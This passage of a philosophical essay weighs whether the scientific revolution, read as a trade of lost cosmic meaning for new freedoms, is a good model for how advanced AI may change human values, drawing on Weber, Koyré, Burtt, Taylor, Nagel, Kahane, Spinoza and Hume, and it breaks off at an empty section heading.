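# Disenchantment and new freedoms: the scientific revolution as a model for how advanced AI may change human values

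## The historical pattern and the claim about AI

The scientific revolution was the change in astronomy and physics that began with Nicolaus Copernicus's 1543 book on the motions of the planets and is usually said to have ended with Isaac Newton's *Principia* in 1687. It replaced a picture of the world that educated Europeans had held, with variations, since antiquity. Many writers have described this change as a trade in which people lost the belief that the world had purposes and a special place for them, and gained more freedom to think, believe and live as they chose. Some writers now expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to bring a similar trade.

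The Viennese physicist Karl Svozil (2019), in *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times*, makes nearly the whole claim in two pages. He treats the history of science as a series of humiliations, a word he takes from Sigmund Freud. Astronomers removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, and the theory of evolution put humans on a continuum with plants and animals. People lost a sense of purpose along with their rank. But Svozil sees no reason to grieve, because he thinks "gains in individual dignity, loss of fear, and self-determination" have more than made up for it. His evidence is that very few people would seriously consider going back.

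He then concedes that the lack of alternatives "may even worsen the desperation". This concession matters because someone who has stopped believing in the old cosmos cannot choose to believe in it again, however consoling it was. People may therefore refuse to go back because the evidence for the new astronomy is strong, and we can learn little from their refusal about whether life under it is better.

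Machine intelligence comes first on Svozil's list of future humiliations, followed by contact with alien life and the possibility that humans live in a simulation. He hypothesizes that any general-purpose computer with enough time and memory will eventually develop intelligence and, in a stronger version, consciousness as well. He considers the objection that losing at Go to a program may be no more humiliating than losing a marathon to a car, but is inclined to believe that general cognitive superiority "feels" very different from superiority in a physical skill or a game. He offers little argument for this. He expects the machines' philosophy and science to be fascinating, and leaves open whether humans will survive their supremacy. He does not promise that this humiliation will bring compensations as the earlier ones did, so the hopeful half of the claim about AI rests on the historical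 pattern.

### The cosmos before Copernicus

Aristotle held that a full explanation may have to mention four kinds of cause: the matter a thing consists of, its form, whatever started the change, and the end for the sake of which the thing exists or happens, called the final cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* sets out his main defence of final causes, which compares rain with teeth. Rain falls because warm air rises, cools and becomes water. If the corn grows as a result, that is a coincidence. An opponent might explain teeth in the same way, by saying that some animals happened to grow sharp teeth in front and broad ones behind, and survived, while others did not, and died. Aristotle answered that coincidence cannot explain regularity. Teeth regularly grow in this arrangement, and it regularly suits what the animal eats, so he concluded that they grow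 this way for the sake of biting and chewing.

Aristotle did not think that everything had a final cause. An eclipse of the Moon, for example, had none. A final cause did not require a mind that intended the result, but the end had to be something good. Knowing what teeth were for meant knowing something about what was good for the animal, so a description of nature included evaluations. Christian thinkers added a mind that intended these ends. The philosopher Michael Ruse describes how Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, adopted the idea that natural bodies act for an end and used it to argue for the existence of a designing God.

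The same cosmos also had a hierarchy of places. Earth, water, air and fire lay below the Moon, where they changed, decayed and moved in straight lines towards or away from the centre. Everything above the Moon consisted of a fifth, unchanging element that moved in circles. The University of Oxford's *The fifth element and medieval cosmology* reproduces the scheme from the standard medieval textbook, written by Johannes de Sacrobosco around 1230. The Earth is in the middle, surrounded by shells of water, air and fire, then the spheres of the seven "planets" (including the Moon and Sun), then the fixed stars and two further spheres.

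In the medieval universe, higher places had greater worth. The historian James Hannam, in *Medieval Science in Medieval Fiction*, explains that the centre was the bottom of this universe, a region of decay and the logical location for hell. Dante put Lucifer there. Humans lived just above, which is one reason some historians doubt that Copernicus demoted humanity. The scheme still gave people a settled rank, below God and the angels and above animals, plants and minerals. It also let them find lessons in nature. In medieval books of beasts, the pelican kills its chicks and revives them after three days with its own blood, and Christian readers took this as an image of the resurrection. Worth that rests on an assigned place in such an order can be called positional dignity.

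### What each discovery replaced

Copernicus changed less of this than his reputation suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolaus Copernicus* (2004), most scholars trace his discontent to the equant, an off-centre point around which the ancient astronomer Ptolemy had treated the planets' motion as uniform. Copernicus wanted real uniform circular motion, as Aristotle had demanded. He put the Sun at rest near the centre and made the Earth a planet. This gave the planets a single order in which those farther out took longer to go round, from 80 days for Mercury to 30 years for Saturn. He kept the circles and Aristotle's doctrine that heavy matter presses towards the centre of the Earth, though it was no longer clear why it should once the Earth had left the middle of the universe. Most astronomers of the next two generations admired the removal of the equant. Those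 at Wittenberg, a leading centre for the study of his book, used some of his mathematics but rejected the moving Earth.

Galileo challenged the division between the heavens and the Earth. With his telescope he found mountains and valleys on the Moon and four moons circling Jupiter. These findings, which he published in March 1610, showed that the heavens contained things rather like the Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galileo Galilei* (2005) describes his larger achievement as replacing Aristotle's five elements, each with its own natural motion, with one kind of matter that follows the same mathematical rules everywhere.

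In 1687 Newton concluded that the force holding the planets in their orbits is the same in kind as the weight of bodies on Earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, this ended for good the view that the heavens need one science and the region below the Moon another. Pierre-Simon Laplace added the "clockwork universe" about a century later. It is not in the *Principia*, though people often credit it to Newton.

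The people doing this work still saw purpose in nature. Newton looked for God in it, and the Dutch anatomist Jan Swammerdam announced that he could prove God's providence from the anatomy of a louse. Anatomy was a natural place to look for such proof. Physicists could describe the motion of a falling stone or a planet without asking what it was for, but the parts of animals still looked made for their uses, as teeth had to Aristotle.

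Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained how teeth could regularly fit an animal's food without coincidence or an end that guides growth. Animals vary, those whose variations suit their circumstances leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the variations. The animals alive today therefore descend from those whose teeth worked. *Darwin and Design* (2022) stresses that Darwin fully accepted the appearance of design in organisms and denied only that it calls for a designer. The American botanist Asa Gray wrote that adaptations now appeared as "final results rather than final causes", and asked whether that destroyed the old ideas of purpose or merely rebuilt them.

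Writers extend the pattern past the scientific revolution mainly because people in 1687 still saw purpose in living things and set humans apart from the animals, so a story about the loss of both beliefs has to include Darwin. Freud's list of blows to human pride, which *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) applies to AI, made the pairing of Copernicus with Darwin familiar. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) adds to the series the loss of Euclidean geometry's privileged standing as a source of truths known without experience. But Copernicus's and Darwin's books appeared more than three hundred years apart, to publics with different churches and schools, so evidence that Darwin unsettled people doesn't show that Copernicus did.

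### Disenchantment in two senses

The loss is usually called disenchantment, and the usual source is *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber asked whether his audience knew more about the conditions of their own lives than members of societies without modern science. He thought they hardly did. Unless he is a physicist, a man who rides the streetcar has no idea what makes it go, whereas a hunter knows his tools thoroughly. But the passenger believes he could find out if he wanted to. Disenchantment, in the exact sense, is holding this belief about everything. People who hold it think that no mysterious, incalculable forces are at work and that "one can, in principle, master all things by calculation", so they have no need of magic to win over the spirits.

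This definition does not mention unhappiness or require anyone to understand much. Newton's gravity fits it rather well, since astronomers could calculate gravity's effects even though Newton admitted that he could not give the reason for its properties. Weber thought the process had been under way in Western culture for millennia, rather than since Copernicus, and that science was its most important part.

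In the looser sense, disenchantment means the loss of meaning that many people think follows from this belief. Weber drew this conclusion himself, using a separate argument about progress and death. In the lecture's closing passage, which Washington Monthly's *Max Weber's Birthday* (2014) reprinted, he said that the "ultimate and most sublime values" had retreated from public life into mysticism and private relations. But a person can hold the belief without drawing that conclusion. Many people think everything is calculable in principle and still find their lives meaningful, while some who believe in spirits are miserable.

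### Three kinds of change

Much of the writing on this subject conflates three changes that need separate evidence: changes in what people believe about the world, in how meaningful the world and their lives feel to them, and in what they value or permit.

People's beliefs about the world can change greatly without making it feel consistently more or less meaningful to them. Swammerdam saw providence in the new anatomy. Two centuries later the young Friedrich Nietzsche, whom Svozil quotes, wrote that the human intellect looked "aimless and arbitrary" within nature. Both men worked from a scientific picture of the world, but how each felt about it depended on what else he brought to it.

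People can become less tolerant of an idea even as belief in it spreads. In 1600 the Catholic Church had no official position on the Copernican system. In March 1616, as Galileo was drawing attention to the system, the Church suspended Copernicus's book until it was corrected. In 1633 the Inquisition convicted Galileo of "vehement suspicion of heresy" and put him under house arrest for the rest of his life. For Catholics, the new astronomy at first reduced freedom of thought. Svozil also counts the burning of Giordano Bruno in 1600 among the harms of the transition, but Bruno's death had nothing to do with his Copernican writings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

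In Aristotle's physics, natural things had ends, and an end was by definition something good, so people could move easily from beliefs about nature to beliefs about value. They can't do this once they stop finding ends in nature. The fact that the Earth moves, or that humans descend from other animals, does not by itself imply how anyone should live. "Value change" here means a lasting shift in what people hold to be good, permitted or worth living for. If values changed in this sense after such findings, something else must have helped cause the change, perhaps a further argument, a church's loss of authority or a rise in wealth.

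Svozil's three gains illustrate the mixture. Freedom from fear is a feeling, while self-determination depends largely on what others permit. Dignity is harder to classify, because he says people both lost and gained it. This is consistent if people lost positional dignity and in exchange gained intellectual dignity, the worth that comes from being able to find out the truth through one's own effort.

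### The claim in four steps

With these distinctions the claim comes apart into four steps, any of which can fail while others stand.

Step 1: Scientific discovery took meaning out of the world.

Step 2: The same discoveries opened new freedoms in thought, belief and conduct.

Step 3: The gain in freedom outweighed the loss of meaning.

Step 4: Advanced AI is like those discoveries in the respects that produced the loss and the gain.

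Step 1 fails if the older view of the cosmos never gave people as exalted a place as later writers supposed, or if people's beliefs changed but their sense of meaning did not. Thinkers who agree with Weber that the loss was real and lasting defend this step, while historians who doubt that Copernican astronomy demoted humanity dispute it. Evidence about how scientific findings affect people's beliefs and sense of purpose is directly relevant.

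The difficult word in Step 2 is "same". *The Reception of the Copernican Revolution Among Provençal Humanists* (2017) states the step without qualification, saying that with Newton, science "helped break down the constraints imposed by faith". Svozil describes a less direct route, in which technology, productivity and trade made people richer, and better material conditions then contributed to more liberal politics. He also says that the open circulation of scientific findings wore away old beliefs. If greater wealth was the main cause of the new freedom, the astronomers deserve less of the credit, and AI that upset people's view of themselves without making them better off could not be expected to free them. Defenders of the view that the loss made people freer therefore have to show how discovery itself did so. Whether discoveries change values at all is a question about Step 2 as much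 as Step 1.

Step 3 can be false even if steps 1 and 2 are true. Judging it requires weighing different kinds of goods, and weighing some people's losses against other people's gains, since those who lost a consoling picture of the heavens often died before anyone enjoyed the new freedoms. Someone who believes in lasting loss and someone who believes in liberation may agree about most of the history and still disagree about step 3. With AI, the judgment also depends on who would hold the new freedoms and how quickly they would reach everyone else.

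Step 4 is the only one about the future. Some writers call AI another decentering, meaning a discovery or invention that takes from humans a special place they believed they held. Their opponents reply that Copernicus and Darwin left human abilities as they were. They argue that a machine that outthinks people threatens intellectual dignity, which made up for the earlier losses. The evidence to look for is then how people are affected when machines outdo them at work they care about. If this step fails, AI might still change human values. It might take a great deal of meaning from people, or free them from a great deal of drudgery and fear, but the scientific revolution would no longer be a reason to expect either.

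## The view that the loss was real and lasting

On this view, people used to discover what was worth living for, much as they discovered the height of a mountain, and the new science left them to decide it for themselves. This could be true even if nobody was happier before Copernicus. No single writer gives the whole argument, but the separate contributions fit together as follows.

Premise 1: Before the scientific revolution, educated Europeans took purpose and worth to be features of the world.

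Premise 2: The new physics described the world, with great success, without mentioning either.

Premise 3: People who no longer find purpose and worth in the world have to choose what to value.

Premise 4: A value that people have chosen lacks the authority of one that they have found.

Conclusion: Science took away something that neither science nor choice can replace.

Physics explains events without referring to purposes. To conclude that the world has no purposes, people also had to believe that physics leaves out nothing real. A map of a city's water pipes, for example, leaves out the museums, but nobody concludes from it that the city has none.

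### How worth dropped out of nature

In *From the Closed World to the Infinite Universe* (1957), the historian Alexandre Koyré described the scientific revolution as the "destruction of the Cosmos". The Cosmos was his name for the old picture of a finite, ranked world, in which a thing's worth determined its place. The universe that replaced it had no definite limits, and every part of it was on the same level. Scientists stopped appealing to perfection, harmony, meaning and aim, and the result was "the divorce of the world of value and the world of facts". Other historians stressed people's turn from the next life to this one, or from contemplating nature to mastering it, but Koyré thought these changes expressed a deeper one.

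On this account, people lost a universe in which everything had a rank, whether their own place in it had been high or low. According to *Alexandre Koyré and the traditional interpretation of the anthropological consequences*, Koyré understood that the Earth's central position had made it both the best and the worst of places. Even people with a low rank could know what was higher, but in a universe without ranks nothing is higher or lower.

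The American philosopher E. A. Burtt had given a more detailed account a generation earlier, in *The Metaphysical Foundations of Modern Physical Science* (1925). He began with medieval people who believed that nature existed for their sake. They thought it was as true to say that rain fell to nourish their crops as to say that it fell because the clouds expelled it. Aristotle had called the benefit to the crops a coincidence, so in this respect they saw even more purpose in nature than he did.

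Galileo held that size, shape and motion, which mathematicians could handle, belonged to bodies themselves, while colours, sounds and smells were effects that bodies produced in the senses. René Descartes assigned whatever mathematicians could not treat to a separate substance, the thinking mind. He defended the division by saying that geometrical qualities are more permanent, but Burtt objected that colour and resistance are just as constant, since nobody meets a body that has neither. Burtt thought Descartes's real criterion was whether a quality could be treated mathematically.

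Galileo and Descartes moved pleasures, griefs, loves, ambitions and purposes out of nature, and a human life consists largely of such things. Burtt wrote that man now appeared as an "irrelevant spectator" of a world that was "hard, cold, colourless, silent, and dead". God, who had been the end towards which everything tended, became the cause that set a mechanical world in motion. Burtt also reported that the seventeenth-century English philosopher Henry More listed twenty attributes that God and space share, including "eternal", "necessary" and "omnipresent", but not "good", "just" or "loving". Koyré made the same point at the end of his book, where he wrote that the infinite universe inherited the attributes of God that concern how a thing exists, and that the departing God took the rest away.

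Burtt did not think that physics required any of this. Scientists had found a method that worked on measurable qualities, then concluded that only those qualities were real. Newton's success with gravity made this conclusion look as well proved as his law. Burtt asked his readers to reject it. If he was right, people lost the purposeful world partly through bad philosophy, and better philosophy might restore it. But he also listed philosophers who had tried to give humans back their importance, from Berkeley and Kant to William James and Henri Bergson, and observed that they had constantly failed to convince most people. If able critics could not correct the mistake in two centuries, its effect was much the same as if the conclusion had been true.

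Later historians have doubted parts of Burtt's account. Chatzigeorgiou (2020), in *How the Mind-World Problem Shaped the History of Science*, reports Gary Hatfield's objection that people can apply mathematics to physical problems without believing that reality is fundamentally mathematical. Hatfield found a clear case of that belief only in Kepler. Lorraine Daston added that Burtt read a twentieth-century idea of metaphysics into seventeenth-century authors. These criticisms weaken Burtt's account of what Galileo and Newton thought more than his account of how later readers interpreted the physics, and the loss depends more on those readers.

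### Choosing among gods

Weber assumed that science had emptied the world of purposes, and asked what people could put in their place. He thought hardly anyone except a few "big children" among the natural scientists still expected astronomy or biology to teach them the meaning of the world.

Scientists could not supply a replacement, because every science presupposes that its own results are worth having. In Weber's example, doctors presuppose that they should preserve life and reduce suffering. They know how to keep a dying patient alive, but they cannot determine scientifically whether they should do so when the patient begs them to stop. A teacher can help someone choose between values by explaining what means an end requires, what else will follow from it, and which positions are consistent with one another, but the individual then has to decide. Weber compared the competing values to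 ancient gods who have risen from their graves as impersonal forces. Someone who follows the Sermon on the Mount will not resist evil, while someone who follows an ethic of manly dignity must resist it or share the blame when it wins. Nobody can refute either ethic scientifically, so each person has to decide "which is God for him and which is the devil".

Weber came close to arguing that a chosen value has less authority than a found one when he mocked intellectuals who decorate a private chapel with sacred images from all over the world. He called this "plain humbug or self-deception". These intellectuals wanted what believers have, and picked a faith to get it. But they could take down an image whenever they tired of it, whereas a believer obeys a command because she thinks God gave it, whether or not obedience suits her.

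The same difficulty arises outside religion. Suppose a woman has given her life to her country and says she did so because she chose to. If she had a reason for the choice, the reason existed before she chose, and she found it. If she had no reason, she might as well have chosen something else. Either way, the choice itself gives the value no authority. Many people would answer that choosing freely makes a life one's own, but that describes what they gained and doesn't undo the loss.

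Weber took another argument, about death, from Leo Tolstoy. Abraham, or some peasant of the past, could die "satiated with life" because he had received what life had to offer and had no puzzles left that he wished to solve. A modern person lives amid endless progress and dies having seen only a tiny part of it, so he can grow tired of life but never satiated with it. Scientists know this especially well, since they expect their own work to be out of date in ten, twenty or fifty years.

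This argument seems weaker than the one about choice. Weber took his contented Abraham from the Book of Genesis and offered no evidence that real herdsmen died satisfied. The argument also applies only to people who measure their lives by progress, not to someone who cares mainly about her family or garden.

### Whether knowledge makes up for the loss

Intellectual dignity is the obvious candidate to replace what was lost. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal wrote the best-known descriptions of both the loss and this replacement. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) quotes Pascal saying that he fills a little space in an immensity of spaces "which know nothing of me", and that their eternal silence frightens him. Pascal was preparing a defence of Christianity, so he may have meant to frighten unbelievers rather than to confess his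 own fear. In another passage he called man a reed, the feeblest thing in nature, but a thinking reed. Even if the universe crushed man, Pascal wrote, man would still be nobler than the universe, because he would know that he was dying.

Burtt thought that man's ability to discover the real world was little consolation. It was the only thing man still had in common with that world, and it did not make him its equal.

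In the third essay of *The Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche wrote that since Copernicus man has been on a downward slope, rolling ever further from his starting point and towards nothingness. The remark is part of an argument about asceticism, the ideal of denying oneself for the sake of something higher, which he thought scientists had inherited from Christianity. In his view, they gave up comforting beliefs for truth as monks gave up comforts for God, and they took pride in how little they had come to think of humanity. If so, the intellectual dignity that supposedly made up for people's lost rank was itself inherited, and it rests on a faith that truth is worth any sacrifice. People who question everything will eventually question that faith too. Weber made a similar point more calmly when he said that no one can prove scientifically that the results of science are worth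 knowing.

It's hard to say how many people ever felt this way. Kahane collects laments from Joseph Conrad, the young Bertrand Russell and others, but they were professional writers, and he grants that such anxiety is "by no means universal". Surveys of how meaningful people find their lives are a better guide. Haesler nevertheless postulates in *Koyrés Vermächtnis* that the Copernican Revolution was the deepest trauma in history. In *Narcissistic Depressive Technoscience*, published in The New Atlantis, the psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs writes that premodern people could be certain of their value as images of God. He thinks their descendants feel abandoned, compensate by controlling nature, and now look for their own reflection in intelligent machines. Fuchs probably exaggerates the certainty, since medieval Christians also believed that God might send them to hell.

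### The porous self and the buffered self

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (2008) argues in *Buffered and porous selves* that people lost a way of experiencing the world, not just a set of beliefs. In his account, people five hundred years ago had "porous" selves. Spirits, demons and cosmic forces could enter them, and meanings lay in objects as well as in minds. Pilgrims brought home phials from Canterbury containing a tiny drop of Thomas Becket's blood, which they thought could cure any illness and even make them better people. Modern Westerners have "buffered" selves, with a firm boundary between the mind and everything outside it, so they accept that a liquid can cure a particular disease but not that it can contain goodness.

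Taylor illustrates the difference with melancholy. A modern man who feels depressed may be relieved to hear that the cause is his body chemistry, because he can then tell himself that things are not really as bleak as they seem. His ancestor would have got no such relief from hearing about black bile. He took black bile to be melancholy itself, not just its cause, so the news would only have confirmed that his melancholy was real.

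Buffered people no longer fear spirits, and they can order their own lives. But Taylor argues that they lost a way of experiencing the world, which is more than some false beliefs. In his view this explains why the loss has lasted, since a good argument can change a person's beliefs but can't make a phial of liquid feel holy. He thinks even Wordsworth and Rilke could evoke only a fragile version of the old experience. People now go to films about the uncanny to enjoy a shiver. Their peasant ancestors, he remarks, would have thought them insane, because nobody enjoys a shiver at something that really terrifies them.

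Taylor can't directly observe how sixteenth-century peasants experienced the world, so he reasons back from people who live with spirits today. One example, Celestine, comes from a book by the anthropologist Birgit Meyer. Celestine walked home with her mother and a stranger in a white gown, but her mother later denied having seen him. The stranger turned out to be a spirit called Sowlui, who pressed Celestine into his service. Taylor says Sowlui's presence was simply a fact of her world, as the keyboard he is typing on is a fact of his. Many early modern Europeans plausibly experienced spirits this way, though one modern case can't establish it.

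Science also plays a modest part in Taylor's account. Christian reformers started disenchantment when they condemned all use of spiritual power independent of God. In *The buffered self and the battle of ideas* (2007), he adds that the buffered self developed through the modern state, early capitalism and disciplinary institutions. Readers who accept his description of the loss therefore have less reason to blame the scientific revolution for it.

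### What Darwin took away

Darwin's theory took away the kind of proof of God's providence that Swammerdam had found in the anatomy of a louse, and it removed the line between humans and animals. Natural selection, which Darwin put in place of design, also depends on many early deaths. In 1860 he wrote to Asa Gray that he could not persuade himself that a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created wasps whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars.

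The end of human separateness affected the mind, which the physicists had left alone. Descartes had held that the mind was not part of the mechanical world, and Pascal had based human dignity on thought. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) Darwin argued that the human mind, including the conscience, differs from the minds of the higher animals in degree and not in kind. He wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. This threatens found values more directly than anything in Newton does, because it explains why people have moral convictions, which physics had merely left out of its description of the world. The explanation seems to work equally well whether the convictions are true or false.

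Alfred Tennyson published *In Memoriam* in 1850, nine years before Darwin's *Origin*. Readers often take the poem as a record of the shock that Darwin caused, and its phrase "Nature, red in tooth and claw" does sound like natural selection. But Tennyson began it after his friend Arthur Hallam died in 1833. He had also been reading geology, and the fossils in the cliffs suggested to him that nature protects whole species no more than single lives. Geology and grief were enough to make nature look indifferent before the *Origin* appeared, though they did not settle what Tennyson believed, since the poem ends in trust in God.

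### Nagel's objection

In "The Absurd" (1971), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that the size and age of the universe have no bearing on whether life is meaningful. People say that nothing they do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replied that if so, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that their present actions won't matter then. He added that if a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one would be infinitely absurd, and that people's lives would be no less absurd if they filled the universe.

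Nagel explained the feeling of absurdity differently. People take their lives seriously, yet they can always step back and see that everything they are serious about is open to doubt. A purpose from above would not end the doubt, because they could step back from that too. He imagined humans learning that other creatures were raising them for food. Humans would then have a role in a larger plan, but that role would not give their lives meaning. If he is right, medieval Europeans were in the same position as everyone since, and science took away nothing that could have answered the doubt.

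People who think the loss was real and lasting should concede that the size of the universe is no reason to think life lacks meaning. Pascal's line about infinite spaces may show only how some people felt. But the four premises don't mention size. A tiny universe with every part on the same level would have ended the cosmos Koyré describes just as thoroughly.

Nagel's example of the humans raised for food also leaves out how good the old purposes were. For Aristotle, an end was always something good. The medieval Christian's end, in words that Burtt quotes, was to know God and "enjoy him forever". A woman who believes this can still ask why her purpose matters, but unlike the humans in Nagel's example, she can answer that nothing could be better for her.

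Taylor's account suggests a further reply. To step back from the meanings of things, a person needs a firm boundary between himself and them, and people with porous selves had a much weaker one. Perhaps they could not easily step back far enough to have Nagel's doubt. But Ecclesiastes called everything vanity more than two thousand years ago, so the doubt was at least possible in an enchanted world.

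### Kahane's objection

Kahane agrees that the size of the universe can't reduce the value of anything in it. Pain is as bad in a vast universe as in a small one. But he thinks people who feel insignificant under the night sky have an intelligible worry, which he explains by separating value from significance. A thing's significance is the attention it deserves given everything else of value in view, so it can change even though the thing's value may stay the same. A stain on a suit may deserve some attention on an ordinary day and none at the scene of a terrible accident.

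Kahane argues that humanity may have no competition for attention, even though people imagine competing with everything else when they picture the whole universe. As far as anyone knows, the rest of the universe contains no life, and the explosion of a lifeless planet does not matter in itself. If the conscious beings on Earth are the only ones, they are the only things of value and therefore immensely significant. Humanity is less significant if the universe is full of civilizations, and nobody yet knows which is the case. The philosopher Iskra Fileva, in an essay for the University of Colorado (2023), similarly argues that things matter only because of conscious life, so it is unclear how this planet could matter less than people thought.

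Kahane then reverses the story of loss, arguing that the value of humans was always negligible beside that of a perfect being, even when they believed that the Sun revolved around them. In his view, humans can be the most important thing there is only if God does not exist.

A believer could reply that her worth never depended on outranking anyone. A child with loving parents loses nothing if they are more important than she is. If humans have worth because God made them in his image, that worth comes from their relation to something greater. Kahane allows that a thing's relations might in principle give it value for its own sake.

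Kahane also assumes that humans have value, a premise that the argument for loss puts in doubt. He deliberately sets aside whether the scientific picture of the world leaves room for objective value, meaning value that does not depend on anyone's attitudes. He observes that if that picture rules out objective value, it would do so even in a universe the size of a matchbox. This is true, and it is why his argument does not address the divorce of value from fact that Koyré describes. Humans could be the most significant things in the universe and still have only the value they give themselves. Kahane accepts this, since he thinks that talk of cosmic significance makes sense even if human attitudes are the source of all value.

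His remarks about suffering are harder to answer. Almost nobody, he says, sincerely denies that the prolonged agony of innocent people is bad. People in agony do not choose to think it bad, and they could not decide to think otherwise. So at least one value seems to have kept its authority after Newton and Darwin, and the claim that people must now choose everything they value is too sweeping. The best reply is probably Weber's example of the doctor who agrees that pain is bad but still does not know whether to keep the patient alive. People who agree that agony is bad can rule out cruelty, but they still have to decide what to do with a life that is going well, whereas medieval Christians believed they had discovered the answer.

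## The view that the loss made people freer

People who see the scientific revolution as a liberation argue that a meaning in nature usually came with an instruction. If a comet was a warning from God, people had to repent, and if a woman's body showed what she was for, she was not supposed to do anything else. Medieval Christians who believed they had discovered what a human life is for also had a reason to make their neighbours live accordingly. Anyone who stopped believing in such a meaning lost the reason to obey its instruction.

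If this view is right, the discoveries themselves made people freer. They could have done so by relieving particular fears, weakening the authorities who policed inquiry, ending the belief in natural purposes that had justified ranks and prohibitions, or giving people more power over their own bodies.

### Comets and lightning

Many Europeans took comets for signs of God's anger. In 1705 the English astronomer Edmond Halley used Newton's theory of gravity to argue that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. Johann Georg Palitzsch, a Saxon farmer who studied astronomy, spotted it on Christmas night that year. Because the comet returns about every 76 years regardless of what people do, it is hard to see as a warning.

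Lightning was a more practical worry. The traditional defence was to ring consecrated church bells during a storm, so the ringers stood holding ropes at the foot of the tallest building in the village. In 1784 a German author counted 386 church towers struck and 103 bell-ringers killed by lightning over 33 years. Benjamin Franklin described his lightning rod in his almanac for 1753, and it protected a tower regardless of whether the parishioners had repented of their sins.

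The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, in his *Theological-Political Treatise* of 1670, explained how losing a fear might make people freer. He thought that people who could always manage their affairs with sure judgment, or who were always lucky, would never become superstitious. People look for omens when they are frightened and don't know what to do. Rulers can then present this fear as religion, and their subjects will fight for their own servitude as if it were their salvation. On this account, an astronomer who explains a comet also removes a fear that rulers could use to control people.

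Science has also supplied new fears. Shortly before Halley's comet returned in 1910, astronomers detected the poisonous gas cyanogen in its tail. The Earth was expected to pass through the tail, and some people bought gas masks and "comet pills". They were probably as frightened as their ancestors had been. But nobody could tell them which of their sins had caused the gas, and Spinoza's argument depends more on that difference than on how frightened people were.

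### Who may settle a question about nature

In his *Letter to the Grand Duchess Christina of Tuscany* (1615), Galileo Galilei argued that people studying the physical world should start from sense experience and demonstration, not from passages of scripture. He wrote that the Bible is about salvation and uses language suited to ordinary readers. He repeated a churchman's remark that the Holy Ghost teaches "how one goes to heaven", not how heaven goes.

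Galileo also argued that an order to disbelieve a discovery cannot work. A lawyer or a merchant can change his opinion about a contract under pressure, but an astronomer who has followed a proof cannot decide not to understand it. To get rid of the Copernican system, the Church would have to ban all astronomy and forbid people to look at the sky, where Venus appears round at one time and as a crescent at another. He compared a theologian who rules on astronomy to an absolute monarch with no medical training who insists on prescribing drugs and puts his patients' lives at risk.

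Here a discovery does bear directly on a liberty, because anyone with a good enough telescope could see the phases of Venus, and no authority could alter them. But Galileo wanted this freedom for only a few people. He conceded that if a claim contradicted the Bible and philosophers had not rigorously demonstrated it, everyone should consider it false. He also thanked God for denying authority in such matters to the ignorant, who far outnumbered the people who understood the subject. The letter did not achieve even this limited aim, since the Church suspended Copernicus's book the following year.

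Spinoza asked for much more. According to his title page, a state can allow the freedom to philosophize without endangering piety or peace, and will destroy both if it refuses. His last chapter extends this freedom to everyone and includes the freedom to say what they think. Part of his argument came from the new picture of nature. He held that nature follows fixed laws and that people call events miracles when they don't know the natural causes, so nobody can claim authority on the strength of a miracle.

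Spinoza treated holy objects in the same way. He concludes that "nothing is intrinsically sacred or profane" (*Treatise on Theology and Politics*, trans. Jonathan Bennett, 2007). A temple is sacred while people worship and act justly in it, and stops being sacred when murderers and thieves take it over. If people neglect the Bible, it is only paper and ink. The pilgrims who carried home Thomas Becket's blood believed instead that the holiness was in the phial. Spinoza's argument also protected inquirers. If scripture is sacred because it moves people to love God and their neighbour, an astronomer who contradicts a verse about the Sun does it no harm.

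This is probably the best example of a loss and a freedom that came from the same source. But it was still only an argument in a book. Spinoza published the book anonymously with a false place of publication, and the authorities in Holland banned it in 1674. People could also argue for toleration without physics. Sebastian Castellio, a French theologian, did so for mostly Christian reasons in 1554, after the Calvinists of Geneva had burned Michael Servetus for heresy.

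### Nature without ranks or prohibitions

Aristotle had held that men are by nature better suited to command than women. François Poullain de la Barre, a French follower of Descartes, attacked this belief in *On the Equality of the Two Sexes* (1673). Descartes had separated the mind from the body, and Poullain concluded that "the mind has no sex". He argued that women's bodies therefore had no bearing on whether they could be judges, professors or generals, and he attributed their subordination to custom. Burtt blamed the same separation for leaving humans stranded in a dead world.

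The Scottish philosopher David Hume applied similar reasoning to the prohibition on suicide. In "Of Suicide", published in 1777, after his death, he considered the view that people who kill themselves interfere with God's plan for nature. Hume replied that God governs matter by general laws, and that everyone alters the course of nature, for instance by stepping out of the way of a falling stone. He argued that if a man may divert the Nile, he may divert a few ounces of his own blood. Hume also used the thought that had frightened Pascal as a premise in his argument for liberty, writing that a human life is of no more importance to the universe than an oyster's.

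But people also used science to create new hierarchies. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human stock through selective breeding. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and American surgeons eventually sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws. German doctors sterilized about 400,000 under a 1933 law. The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel ranked the human races by how far he thought they had evolved, and Darwin himself predicted in *The Descent of Man* that "civilised" races would exterminate "savage" ones.

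Those who see the loss as liberating can reply that racial hierarchy was much older than Darwin, and that his theory of common descent contradicted the claim, made by some American defenders of slavery, that the races were separately created species. They can add that eugenicists misread the theory. Natural selection has no goals, but eugenicists treated fitness as a goal that nature sets for humanity, which in effect put a final cause back into biology.

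Both replies seem right, but neither shows that losing the old meanings makes people free. Those meanings protected people as well as confining them. A Christian who believed that God made every human being in his image had a reason to leave a disabled woman alone, and Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilization in 1930, when many scientists and reformers still supported it. Someone who stops believing in natural purposes loses both an argument for subordinating women and an argument for protecting the weak. Poullain reached a liberal conclusion because he already thought that people with equal minds should have equal opportunities, a principle he did not get from physics.

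### Pain without a purpose

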